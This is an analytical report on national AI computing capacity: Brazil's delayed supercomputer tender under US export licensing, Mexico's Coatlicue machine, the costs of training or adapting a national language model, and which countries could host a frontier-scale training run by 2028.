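Science minister Luciana Santos expects the machine to be among the ten most powerful in the world. This looks unrealistic for AI training. Even on the larger estimate, the machine would have about two-thirds of the computing power of Alps, the Swiss machine on which Apertus was trained, and less than a tenth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site.

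The foundation handling the purchase for LNCC first moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, then suspended the tender on 29 October to revise the technical specifications. Bidders will again have 35 working days to respond after it publishes the new version. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, expects the choice of supplier to slip into 2027 and delivery, which may take up to 520 days, to slip into 2028 or even 2029.

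The US rule did not cause the delay, since BIS released it more than two weeks after the suspension. The tender itself had problems. An earlier correction had reduced the weight of price in the scoring from 30% to 10% and given 20% to production in Brazil. The documents also gave two figures for the supplier's performance guarantee, 10% of the contract value in one place and 5% in another.

Politics adds to the uncertainty. Before the October presidential run-off, Queiroz (2026) noted in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* that suppliers did not know how much priority a new government would give the project. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned that the next president could undo it. The project would be harder to abandon after a contract is signed than while the tender is suspended. The funding agreement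 runs until August 2030, but the draft contract makes payments depend on the state funding agency, Finep, releasing the money.

The revision does give the government a chance to plan for the licence requirement, which affects at least three parts of the contract:

- **Payment.** The estimated price is R$959 million, about $166 million at mid-November exchange rates. The supplier receives a third of it on signing, possibly before BIS has decided on a licence. A guarantee covers the full advance, so Brazil should be able to recover the money if BIS refuses, but it would have lost the time.
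- **Delivery.** Bidders gain points for delivering within 360 days. A long BIS review could make that impossible through no fault of the supplier, so the contract should specify who bears the risk.
- **Local production.** Assembling the servers in Brazil would not avoid the requirement. A local factory might be able to import the chips under the remaining exception for manufacturers, but transfers within Brazil also need a licence, so handing the finished machine to LNCC would very likely require one.

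Choosing an American supplier probably wouldn't help either, because the exemption depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, and LNCC is Brazilian. BIS has not stated how it will treat public research bodies. LNCC is well known and has a published purpose, so its application should be one of the easier ones to approve.

The contract already offers a partial way round a delay. Within 180 days, the supplier must provide computing power equal to at least 5% of the machine's, and may provide it remotely from its own site or a cloud service. Queiroz criticises the documents for not clearly requiring this capacity to be in Brazil. But if the chips were in the United States, Brazil would not need a licence to import them, and its researchers could start work while BIS reviewed the main shipment. The study's training run would take 11 to 21 months with that much computing power, so the temporary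 capacity is better suited to smaller models and experiments.

### A second machine from China

Brazil has also prepared an alternative to American suppliers. In August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported a plan for two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, for about R$2 billion. Vilela describes the Chinese project as a partnership between Brazil's national research network, RNP, and the companies Huawei and iFlytek. It would put a supercomputing facility in Rio de Janeiro and develop a national language model and other models in Portuguese. Public investment is estimated at R$1.276 billion over five years, a third more than the Macaíba tender. Operations are due to begin in July 2027.

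If both projects stay on schedule, the Chinese machine will be running at least several months before the Macaíba machine arrives. BIS's new licence requirement therefore strengthens the case for Huawei in Brazil, which is the effect critics of the controls warn about. But the August plan predates the requirement by three months, so the requirement cannot explain why Brazil first turned to China.

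Chinese hardware also has drawbacks. In May 2025, BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which it believes may have been made in breach of US controls. They also need more power for the same work. At the roughly 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent estimated for Horinger, a machine with the smaller of the capacities estimated for Macaíba would draw about 7.6 MW before cooling, instead of 4–5 MW in total.

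Brazil hopes to reduce its dependence on both countries by developing chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard. The government expects that to take 10 to 15 years.

### Mexico's Coatlicue supercomputer

Mexico announced a public supercomputer, Coatlicue, in November 2025. *Comunicado 48/2025* (2025), from Mexico's science ministry, Secihti, lists 14,480 graphics chips, a speed of 314 petaflops and a budget of about 6 billion pesos. IntelliNews' *Mexico to build $327mn supercomputer as it races to close AI gap* (2025) puts the cost at $327 million. Mexico's fastest existing machine runs at 2.3 petaflops (Fortune, 2025).

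The speeds given for Mexico's Coatlicue (314 petaflops) and Brazil's machine (7,200 petaflops) almost certainly refer to different kinds of arithmetic. Coatlicue's speed works out to about 22 trillion operations per second for each of its 14,480 chips. That is low for 16-bit arithmetic, in which even Nvidia's V100 from 2017 reaches 125 trillion. It is plausible for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, in which an A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion. Coatlicue could therefore train models far faster than its headline speed suggests.

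How much faster the run would be depends on the chips. The budget works out at about $22,600 per chip, including all other costs. At the study's prices, an A100 with its share of the server costs $15,600 and an H100 costs $42,900. The money would therefore cover 14,480 A100s but only about half as many H100s, unless prices have fallen a lot. At 30% utilisation, the study's run would take about 26 days on 14,480 A100s and about eight days on the same number of H100s.

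The power supply could be harder to arrange than Malagon and colleagues expected for a national project. Coatlicue would have 14,480 chips, more than six times as many as the study's largest scenario. The study's figures imply that this many A100s would draw about 10 MW. At 1.4 kW each, the same number of H100s would draw about 20 MW. Coatlicue would therefore reach or exceed the study's 10 MW limit, and its site is in Mexico City. That limit was reasonable for a machine built for one model, but many users will share Coatlicue.

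The site is in the Zacatenco district. In June 2026, Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026) placed it on the National Polytechnic Institute's campus there, while *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026) places it at the neighbouring research centre Cinvestav. According to Vazquez, the project was still in soil studies and permitting in early October. The government had brought in the state electricity company, CFE, and the grid operator, Cenace, to secure the power supply.

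The original schedule allowed 24 months from planning to operation, which would have meant late 2027. By June the government planned to start work in August and finish about two years later, according to Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”*. Since permits were still outstanding in October, completion before late 2028 looks unlikely.

Training a language model would also have to compete with other work for time on the machine. The government's priorities include searching 41 billion invoices for tax fraud and using more than 76 years of data to improve weather forecasts. The government also plans to sell computing services to private companies to cover the machine's costs.

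Export controls are a smaller obstacle for Mexico. It could import all 14,480 chips without a destination-based licence. Even if they were H100s, they would have used only 29% of the old quota. But the US Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list that includes Brazil, and Mexico has not yet received its chips. A construction delay therefore also leaves the project exposed to a change in US rules for longer.

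## What holds back runs that stay below the limits

A project that stays below the export and grid limits can still run out of money, wait years for hardware or produce a model that few people use.

Consider a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about three-quarters the size of Apertus 70B's. At 30% utilisation:

5 × 10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 4.7 million H100-hours

Finishing in 90 days would take about 2,170 H100s, which would draw about 3 MW.

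### Prices and queues

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. But 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 22% in the month to early September 2026, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were reportedly turning to H100s. A shortage of new chips can therefore make a small laboratory pay more even if it only wants old ones. That month's rise would have added about $2.8 million to the cost of the example run.

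The reported price of renting an H100 also depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for transactions in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October.

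Newer chips cost much more to rent. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Per unit of peak computing power, that is about 50% more than an H100 at $2.74 an hour, although H100 rents were also rising in late November. A laboratory with enough electricity may do better with the older chip.

Public buyers are at a disadvantage in such a market because they usually fix their budgets long before they sign a contract. A ministry that set its rental budget in early August would have got 18% fewer chip-hours for it a month later. Buying a machine takes longer than renting one, and Brazil's suspended tender allows up to 520 days for delivery.

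### Engineers and failed runs

Faults that are rare on one server become routine on hundreds. Coles and colleagues describe one in the reinforcement learning software for Apertus. Programs on the same server chose network ports at random, and two sometimes chose the same port. The chance of a conflict was about 0.6% at small scale and about 78% on 256 servers, which made long jobs impractical until the engineers corrected the source code. If each server has a 0.6% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one among 256 is 1 − 0.994^256, or 79%, which is consistent with the reported figure. Testing fixes was slow because building a new version of the software package could take 8–10 hours.

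Hardware failures can also interrupt a run. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s. At the same rate per chip, the example run would have about one interruption a day.

Good engineers can save more than they cost. Raising utilisation from 20% to 30% would cut the example run by 2.3 million H100-hours, or $6.4 million at $2.74 an hour. But few people have the experience to do this. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, written partly by people who built Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION models, warns that losing one lead engineer can delay a frontier project by months or years. *Apertus 1.5* lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors.

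Experiments and failed attempts take computing time too. Epoch AI estimates that developing a frontier model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run.

### Text in the national language

If the example model had 70 billion parameters, all of them active, it would train on about 12 trillion tokens. Latam-GPT's developers gathered over 8 terabytes of text from more than 30 institutions, according to Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 2 trillion tokens, a sixth of what the run needs. Developers of a national model therefore have to repeat their text, generate more, or train largely on text from elsewhere.

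SEA-LION's developers could not find enough text online about some subjects, such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, so they collected it through interviews. Copyright owners raised their prices after well-publicised lawsuits against AI companies. The developers also had to create their own tests because no good ones existed for languages such as Lao and Khmer.

### Serving the model

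Apertus 70B takes up about 150 GB of memory, so it needs at least two 80 GB H100s. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB and fits on one. SEA-LION's developers reduced their largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion in version 4, after users told them smaller models were more affordable to run.

Serving a model can eventually cost more than training it. Renting about 530 H100s for a year would cost as much as the example's final run. With few users, serving costs less, but the project achieves little. Three American companies held 88% of the business market for access to language models in 2025, according to a Menlo Ventures report that *Buy versus Build an LLM* cites. A public service can also fail on quality. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

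### A budget for one run

The table shows the cost of the example with rented and purchased chips. It assumes that:

- experiments, failures and post-training use as much computing as the final run
- 25 people work for a year at $200,000 each
- the finished model runs on 100 H100s for a year.

Rented chips cost $2.74 an hour. Purchased chips cost $42,900 each, including their share of a server. Malagon and colleagues assume this price for 2025, and it may now be higher. Electricity costs $110 per MWh, the tariff they use for Brazil.

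| Item | Rented | Purchased |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $12.8 million | – |
| Experiments, failures and post-training | $12.8 million | – |
| 2,170 H100s with servers | – | $93 million |
| Electricity for training and experiments | In the rent | $1.4 million |
| Staff | $5 million | $5 million |
| Serving for a year | $2.4 million | $0.1 million |
| **Total** | **$33 million** | **$99.5 million** |

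Computing is the largest cost in both cases, with rent making up about 85% of the first total and chips and servers 93% of the second. For a project that rents, the biggest uncertainty is the amount of experimentation. Across Epoch AI's range, the rent for all development would be $15 million to $51 million.

Buying costs three times as much but leaves the country with a machine it can use for years. A purchased H100 becomes cheaper than a rented one after about 23 months of continuous use, or 17 months at the advertised rate of $3.53. A laboratory that plans a single model should therefore rent, while a country with a steady queue of projects could save money by buying. The table leaves out the building, text licences and import duty. In Brazil, duty alone would add about $15 million to the purchase price.

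### How good the models are

*Apertus 1.5* compares its Swiss model with others. The Swiss team ran every evaluation itself, with extended reasoning switched off. The table gives percentage scores for three publicly backed models: Apertus, the European EuroLLM and K2-V2 from the United Arab Emirates. The last two columns show Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

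| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM-22B | K2-V2 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 66.5 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 69.8 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

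Apertus trails Gemma by 28 points on academic subjects, and local knowledge narrows the gap to 8 points on questions about Switzerland. Gemma leads on both with less than half as many parameters, which also makes it cheaper to serve. These results are more credible because the Swiss team had every reason to present its own model favorably.

More chips would not necessarily have helped the first Apertus 70B. Its training took 6 million chip-hours, close to the roughly 7 million Meta used for Llama 3.3 70B, but in tests by Apertus's Swiss developers it scored 44.7 on MMLU-Pro and Llama scored 71.1. Differences in training text and post-training probably explain much of the gap. The Swiss developers used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out. In version 1.5, the later stages of post-training raised the 70B model's score from 46.3 to 56.9.

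Apertus does much better at translation into Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Bilingual judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1 out of 100, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM-22B and 0 for the French model Ministral 3 8B. The judges came from the team and its professional contacts, and they did not rate Gemma or Qwen. The small Apertus also led by a wide margin on an automatic measure of translation into Romansh, in a comparison that included Gemma 4 31B.

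The team attributes this lead to post-training aimed at Romansh. Developers could probably train a foreign model on the same examples, so the result is better evidence for the value of local data than for that of training from scratch.

There is less independent evidence for other languages. Malaysia's ILMU reportedly beats global models on Malay tests, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* cites the developer's own website for this claim.

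### Better methods need less computing

Better model designs, cleaner text and better training settings reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers measure the rate of this improvement by finding newer models that match an older one's test scores and comparing the FLOP used to train them. If a model released a year later needed a third as many FLOP, the rate is threefold a year.

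The latest published estimates of how fast the computing needed to reach a given ability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). They differ so much partly because few models are close enough in ability to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, illustrates how large the resulting errors can be. If two equally able models came out a month apart and the later one used a fifth of the computing, extending that rate over a year would give an absurd improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

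The low end agrees with an older estimate of 2.83-fold a year, but small runs may gain less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

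GPT-6 Astra's training used an estimated 188 times as many FLOP as the example run. If the improvement applied fully to smaller runs, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra's ability in about five years at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixtyfold rate. By then the best models would have improved too. Leading developers benefit from the same methods, keep many of the best ones secret, and can afford larger runs. A country that repeats a run of the same size every year should get a better model each time, but could still fall further behind.

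### Training from scratch or adapting

Malagon and colleagues argue that a country can do without a frontier model if it has a "strategically sufficient" one, which would meet public needs, run on modest hardware and be open to public audit. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which came within about 10 points of GPT-4o on an index of model quality, although its training took roughly a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4. But Apertus, built by a public team, took twice as much computing as DeepSeek-V3 and is a much weaker model.

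The case for auditing is stronger with Apertus, because its developers publish the training data as well as the parameters, so outsiders can check what went into the model. Building a model also develops skills that are hard to buy later. *Buy versus Build an LLM* calls the disadvantage of putting this off "capability debt".

Another argument is that a foreign company can cut off access to its models. Scale AI, an American company that sells AI services to governments, cites the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example. This is a good reason not to rely on a model that runs only on a foreign company's computers, but it is not a reason to train from scratch rather than adapt an open-weight model, because a government can keep using parameters it has already downloaded.

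The main argument for adapting an existing model is cost. SEA-LION's developers adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages with about 76,000 chip-hours, 1.3% of what Apertus 70B took. Renting that much chip time would cost about $230,000 at autumn 2026 rates. The developers had trained their first models from scratch, partly because the licence for Meta's original LLaMA ruled out commercial use, but they switched to adapting when models with less restrictive licences appeared.

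An article on ICTworks, a website about technology in developing countries, argues that no single country can match global models on cost or quality and that developing countries should build applications on top of them. Its example is the telemedicine platform Intelehealth, which reports halving the time to diagnosis by using global models tuned to local conditions. The figure comes from the author's own organisation, and it does not show how a national model would have performed.

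Adapting an existing model can meet two objections from supporters of training from scratch. The first is that adaptation depends on what the original model has learned. SEA-LION's developers found that open models had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao, but they dealt with this by training further on about 200 billion tokens, at a small fraction of the cost of a new model. The second is that most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, which limits any audit. A country that wants an auditable model can adapt Apertus instead of training its own, though someone has to keep paying for models like Apertus.

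Governments are divided over whether to train language models from scratch or adapt open-weight ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 train from scratch, 19 adapt an open-weight model and four do both.

For a country without a large machine of its own, adapting an existing model looks like the better first project. The rent for the example's final run would pay for the computing in about 55 adaptations the size of SEA-LION's. Switzerland was in a different position because the launch of its Alps supercomputer prompted the Apertus project. A country that already has such a machine doesn't have to find $93 million for chips, but it has to take computing time away from other research.

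## Which countries could host a frontier-scale run

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy about 121,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 100 days. To be ready to host one by the end of 2028, two years from now, a country has to obtain the chips, power them at one site, and find someone to pay.

| Run, over 100 days at 40% utilisation | GB300s | Peak load with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 35 MW |
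| 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 121,000 | 325 MW |
| 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 300,000 | 800 MW |

The middle row is the threshold for the countries below. The largest run of 2028 may be closer to the last row, so a country that barely meets the threshold could already be behind the frontier.

Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi, has a budget of $30 billion for 1 GW of computing. At that rate, a site for the middle row would cost about $7 billion. At the H100 price that Malagon and colleagues use, the chips and servers alone would cost nearly $12 billion. Renting the same capacity for 100 days would cost about $1.8 billion at autumn 2026 rates, if that much were available.

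### How soon a new site could have power

*The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the US foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates how long a large developer needs to get from project approval to the first running chips. The last column applies these estimates to a project approved now.

| Country | Months to first operation | First operation if approved in December 2026 |
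|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before the war with Iran) | 22 | October 2028 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | October 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 |

Most of the other countries studied take two to three years. Reaching the full 100 MW takes another year everywhere, so almost any site meant to run 121,000 GB300s by the end of 2028 must already be under way.

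These estimates feed a financial model of a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries. The model adds up construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a resale value at the end, and discounts later income by about 6% a year. It assumes that:

- a big technology company pays from its own cash
- an hour on a GB200 sells for $10 at first, and the chips are in use 70% of the time
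- revenue is the same in every country
- the owner replaces the chips every four years.

In the United States, a site that could host a frontier-scale run is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay would reduce that value by $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. The UAE therefore ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last.

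The ranking is fragile because a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's lead, and the model assumes revenue is the same in every country. But when the team checked, rental prices in South Korea were 23% higher. The team has only moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines outside the United States, and its estimate for India's grid is based mainly on two projects by one company.

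MEED is much less optimistic about Europe, reporting waits of seven to ten years in the main hubs. The Carnegie paper also reproduces International Energy Agency figures showing waits of five to seven years in the United Kingdom and up to seven in Germany. Much of the gap arises because the Carnegie estimates start only after the developer has its permits and a plan for power, and because they average two cases. In the first, the developer waits for the grid, and in the second, it runs gas turbines until the grid connection arrives. In the United States, these take 30 and 18 months respectively. A developer that cannot burn gas on site, or that wants to build near Frankfurt or London, should plan with the longer figures.

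### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the most advanced large project of the countries considered here apart from China. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42 with American partners. Its status in December 2026 was:

- **Announced:** 5 GW.
- **Under construction:** the first 1 GW, known as Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's median forecast, which the Carnegie paper cites, has it complete in January 2028.
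- **Built but not yet operating:** two buildings for the first 200 MW, which were entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

The same developer is about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, as Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports.

Those first 200 MW could power about 105,000 GB300s, enough to complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about 115 days. The UAE is therefore close to passing the power test two years early.

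In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allocation is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole national quota under the old AI Diffusion Rule. G42 could use its allocation to complete a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take more than eleven months. If the department was counting modules that hold two accelerators each, the time would halve, but G42 would still have far fewer than the 121,000 chips needed to finish in 100 days.

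G42 may be able to get more chips now that the UAE has left country group D:4, and American companies can seek them for their own operations there.

The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). As part of the wider bargain, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The Emirati ambassador also pointed to investments in American data centres and energy when he welcomed the licence (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). A Middle East Institute (2026) memo describes the sale as a core part of the Trump administration's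 "Compute Diplomacy". Few other countries could afford to secure chips through such investments.

Even with enough chips, the campus might not train frontier models. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle is one of the partners, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, which is inference rather than training.

### The war with Iran

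In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the 5 GW across several sites, and are considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase is expected to continue at one site, with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the project makes it harder to destroy but less suitable for a single very large run. However, the 1 GW first phase alone has about four times the power GPT-6 Astra's run would need.

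Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a short war and a prolonged war for the UAE. They assume that a short war delays construction by six months, raises building costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds insurance against war damage that costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. For a prolonged war they double all three figures, and the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

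Both scenarios may be too mild. The paper also cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf had risen to 5% of the amount insured, five times the premium in its worse scenario. At that rate, fully insuring a $7 billion site would cost $350 million a year, though premiums may have fallen since the estimate, and owners could choose to insure only part of a site.

Power supply also limits the full plan. The campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A single 325 MW run would need less than 2% of the country's current demand.

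### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans more than 6 GW of capacity. Much less has visibly been built. Systems with AMD's MI355X chips are operating and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to double it, was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

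Humain also plans up to 84 MW of Nvidia hardware. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, with the first deployments due in late 2026 and newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 MW would power about 11,000 chips. If these match the GB300's performance, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Saudi Arabia could therefore soon host a run at the bottom of the frontier range, though not one as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

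Money is a bigger problem for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180 billion, while Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) reports that Humain is preparing a stock-market listing as the kingdom reins in public spending, and that it may struggle to find enough customers. The cloud company Nebius is the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

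In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an investor blog, breaks this down into $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW and $373 million for substations and lines sized for up to 1 GW. Nexithon infers that grid connections are becoming scarcer than chips, but a sensible developer would pay for lines and substations first whichever was scarcer, because they take longer to build than chips take to arrive.

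### Europe

British, French, German and Nordic buyers face no US licence requirement based on their location, so a European company with enough money could order 121,000 GB300s, but it would have trouble finding enough grid capacity to run them.

The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. If those are GB300s, one gigafactory could complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about four months. So far, the gigafactories have only been announced. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200s, and the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. A year after the expressions of interest, construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

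By one estimate, the EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing capacity than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana.

France has the strongest plans in the EU. It has announced €109 billion in investment commitments and a 1 GW campus that would cost more than $30 billion, with the Emirati fund MGX as a partner. The government has prepared twelve sites where developers already have land permits, and four near power stations where it promises an almost immediate grid connection. The French developer Mistral put billions into data centres in France and Sweden in early 2026, so at least some of the demand is European.

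In Britain, grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. A 720 MW data centre planned in Northumberland is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to its planning documents. The government's AI Growth Zones are meant to speed up connections by as much as five years, but industrial electricity would still cost about three times as much as in the United States. In the Carnegie model, an American data centre spends less than 5% of its revenue on electricity, so it would stay profitable even at three times the price.

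Finland looks quicker because developers there can apply for several permits in parallel and wind farms have given the country spare electricity, although transmission lines are a bottleneck. Sweden, Norway and Denmark also offer some mix of low energy taxes, faster permits and grid investment. But these are small markets for a gigawatt project. Sweden's large cloud and rented data centres had a combined capacity of 0.8 GW in 2025, according to McKinsey, compared with 2.2 GW in the United Kingdom and 36 GW in the United States.

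### South Korea, Japan and India

These three countries can also import advanced chips without a destination licence, but none has a publicly known site ready for a run like GPT-6 Astra's.

As of June 2026, South Korea had no large AI cluster known to be operating. A 325 MW site would be far too large for the proposed exemption from grid-impact assessments, and once assessed, it might have to wait for new power lines. More than half of the country's recent grid upgrades are late, and one major line to the Seoul region is eight years behind its original 2019 date. South Korean companies could probably pay for a large site, and the higher rental prices there would help them recover the cost.

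The Carnegie model does not include Japan. The wait for a grid connection in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, is more than five years, so a developer applying there now could not expect power before 2032. Other regions may be faster, and a developer that already holds a connection would avoid the wait.

India generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the six Gulf states together, but it has difficulty delivering power to particular sites. Transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. The data-centre company Colt opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The Carnegie team estimates that a grid-connected project takes 39 months from approval to first operation.

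The Indian government is trying to attract foreign operators with a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. Opening a year earlier would be worth about as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that faster approvals would achieve the same at lower public cost. That seems right for a government with little money to spare, although it can deliver a tax break more easily than a transmission line.

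### China

China has ample electricity, but export controls limit its access to advanced chips. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and approved almost 100 GW of new coal plants that year. Its large cloud and rented data centres had 20 GW of capacity in 2025, second only to the United States. The state can also override local opposition and direct money, and has put more than $150 billion into the chip and AI supply chain since 2014.

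China is short of chips. The Carnegie paper cites estimates that China produced 1–4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and would produce 1–2% as much in 2026. On that basis, China has enough electricity for every chip it can plausibly produce. Huawei's Horinger site can host a run of 10^26 FLOP, but one the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy the site for most of a year, unless a Chinese company pooled chips from elsewhere or Beijing allowed large imports of Nvidia's H200.

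### Hosting a run and controlling it

The UAE could host a training run without controlling the resulting model, because the company that trains a model decides what goes into it, keeps the parameters and can copy them abroad in minutes. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would supply the land, the electricity and part of the money, but OpenAI would keep the model.

The US government would also have some control over a run hosted abroad, because BIS sets conditions on the chips and can refuse the next shipment. Without new hardware, a site falls behind within a few years. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies but not local ones, so Malaysia could host a run that none of its own companies could carry out without a US licence.

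Hosting a data centre gives a government some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it can tax the data centre, inspect it, require local partners and enforce rules on where data stays. They also compare hosts to oil exporters, who can do harm by cutting off even a small share of world supply. The comparison is imperfect because an exporter that cuts supply still owns the oil. A host that shut down an American data centre would be left with ageing chips and little prospect of replacements, so the threat of a shutdown is most useful if the host never carries it out.

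A country that wants control needs its own developer as the customer, which makes the third test much harder to pass. Renting the chips for a run like GPT-6 Astra's would cost about 55 times the entire $33 million budget of the national project in the previous section. American companies can spread such a cost over hundreds of millions of users. Even Mistral, one of the few developers outside the United States and China investing billions in data centres, would have to commit a large sum to one model.

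### The first test each country fails

The table applies the three tests to a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's by the end of 2028. It counts money from foreign customers, so lack of money is not the first obstacle for any country. For a run under the host's own control, lack of money could stop several countries even if they had the chips and the power.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to host. The UAE's licence already covers more than enough chips for one, and China has the hardware. In Europe, the whole Alps supercomputer could finish one in about nine months at 40% utilisation, and a commercial developer could do it faster with 35 MW in an existing data centre.

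| Country | Chips | 325 MW at one site by end of 2028 | Who pays | Fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
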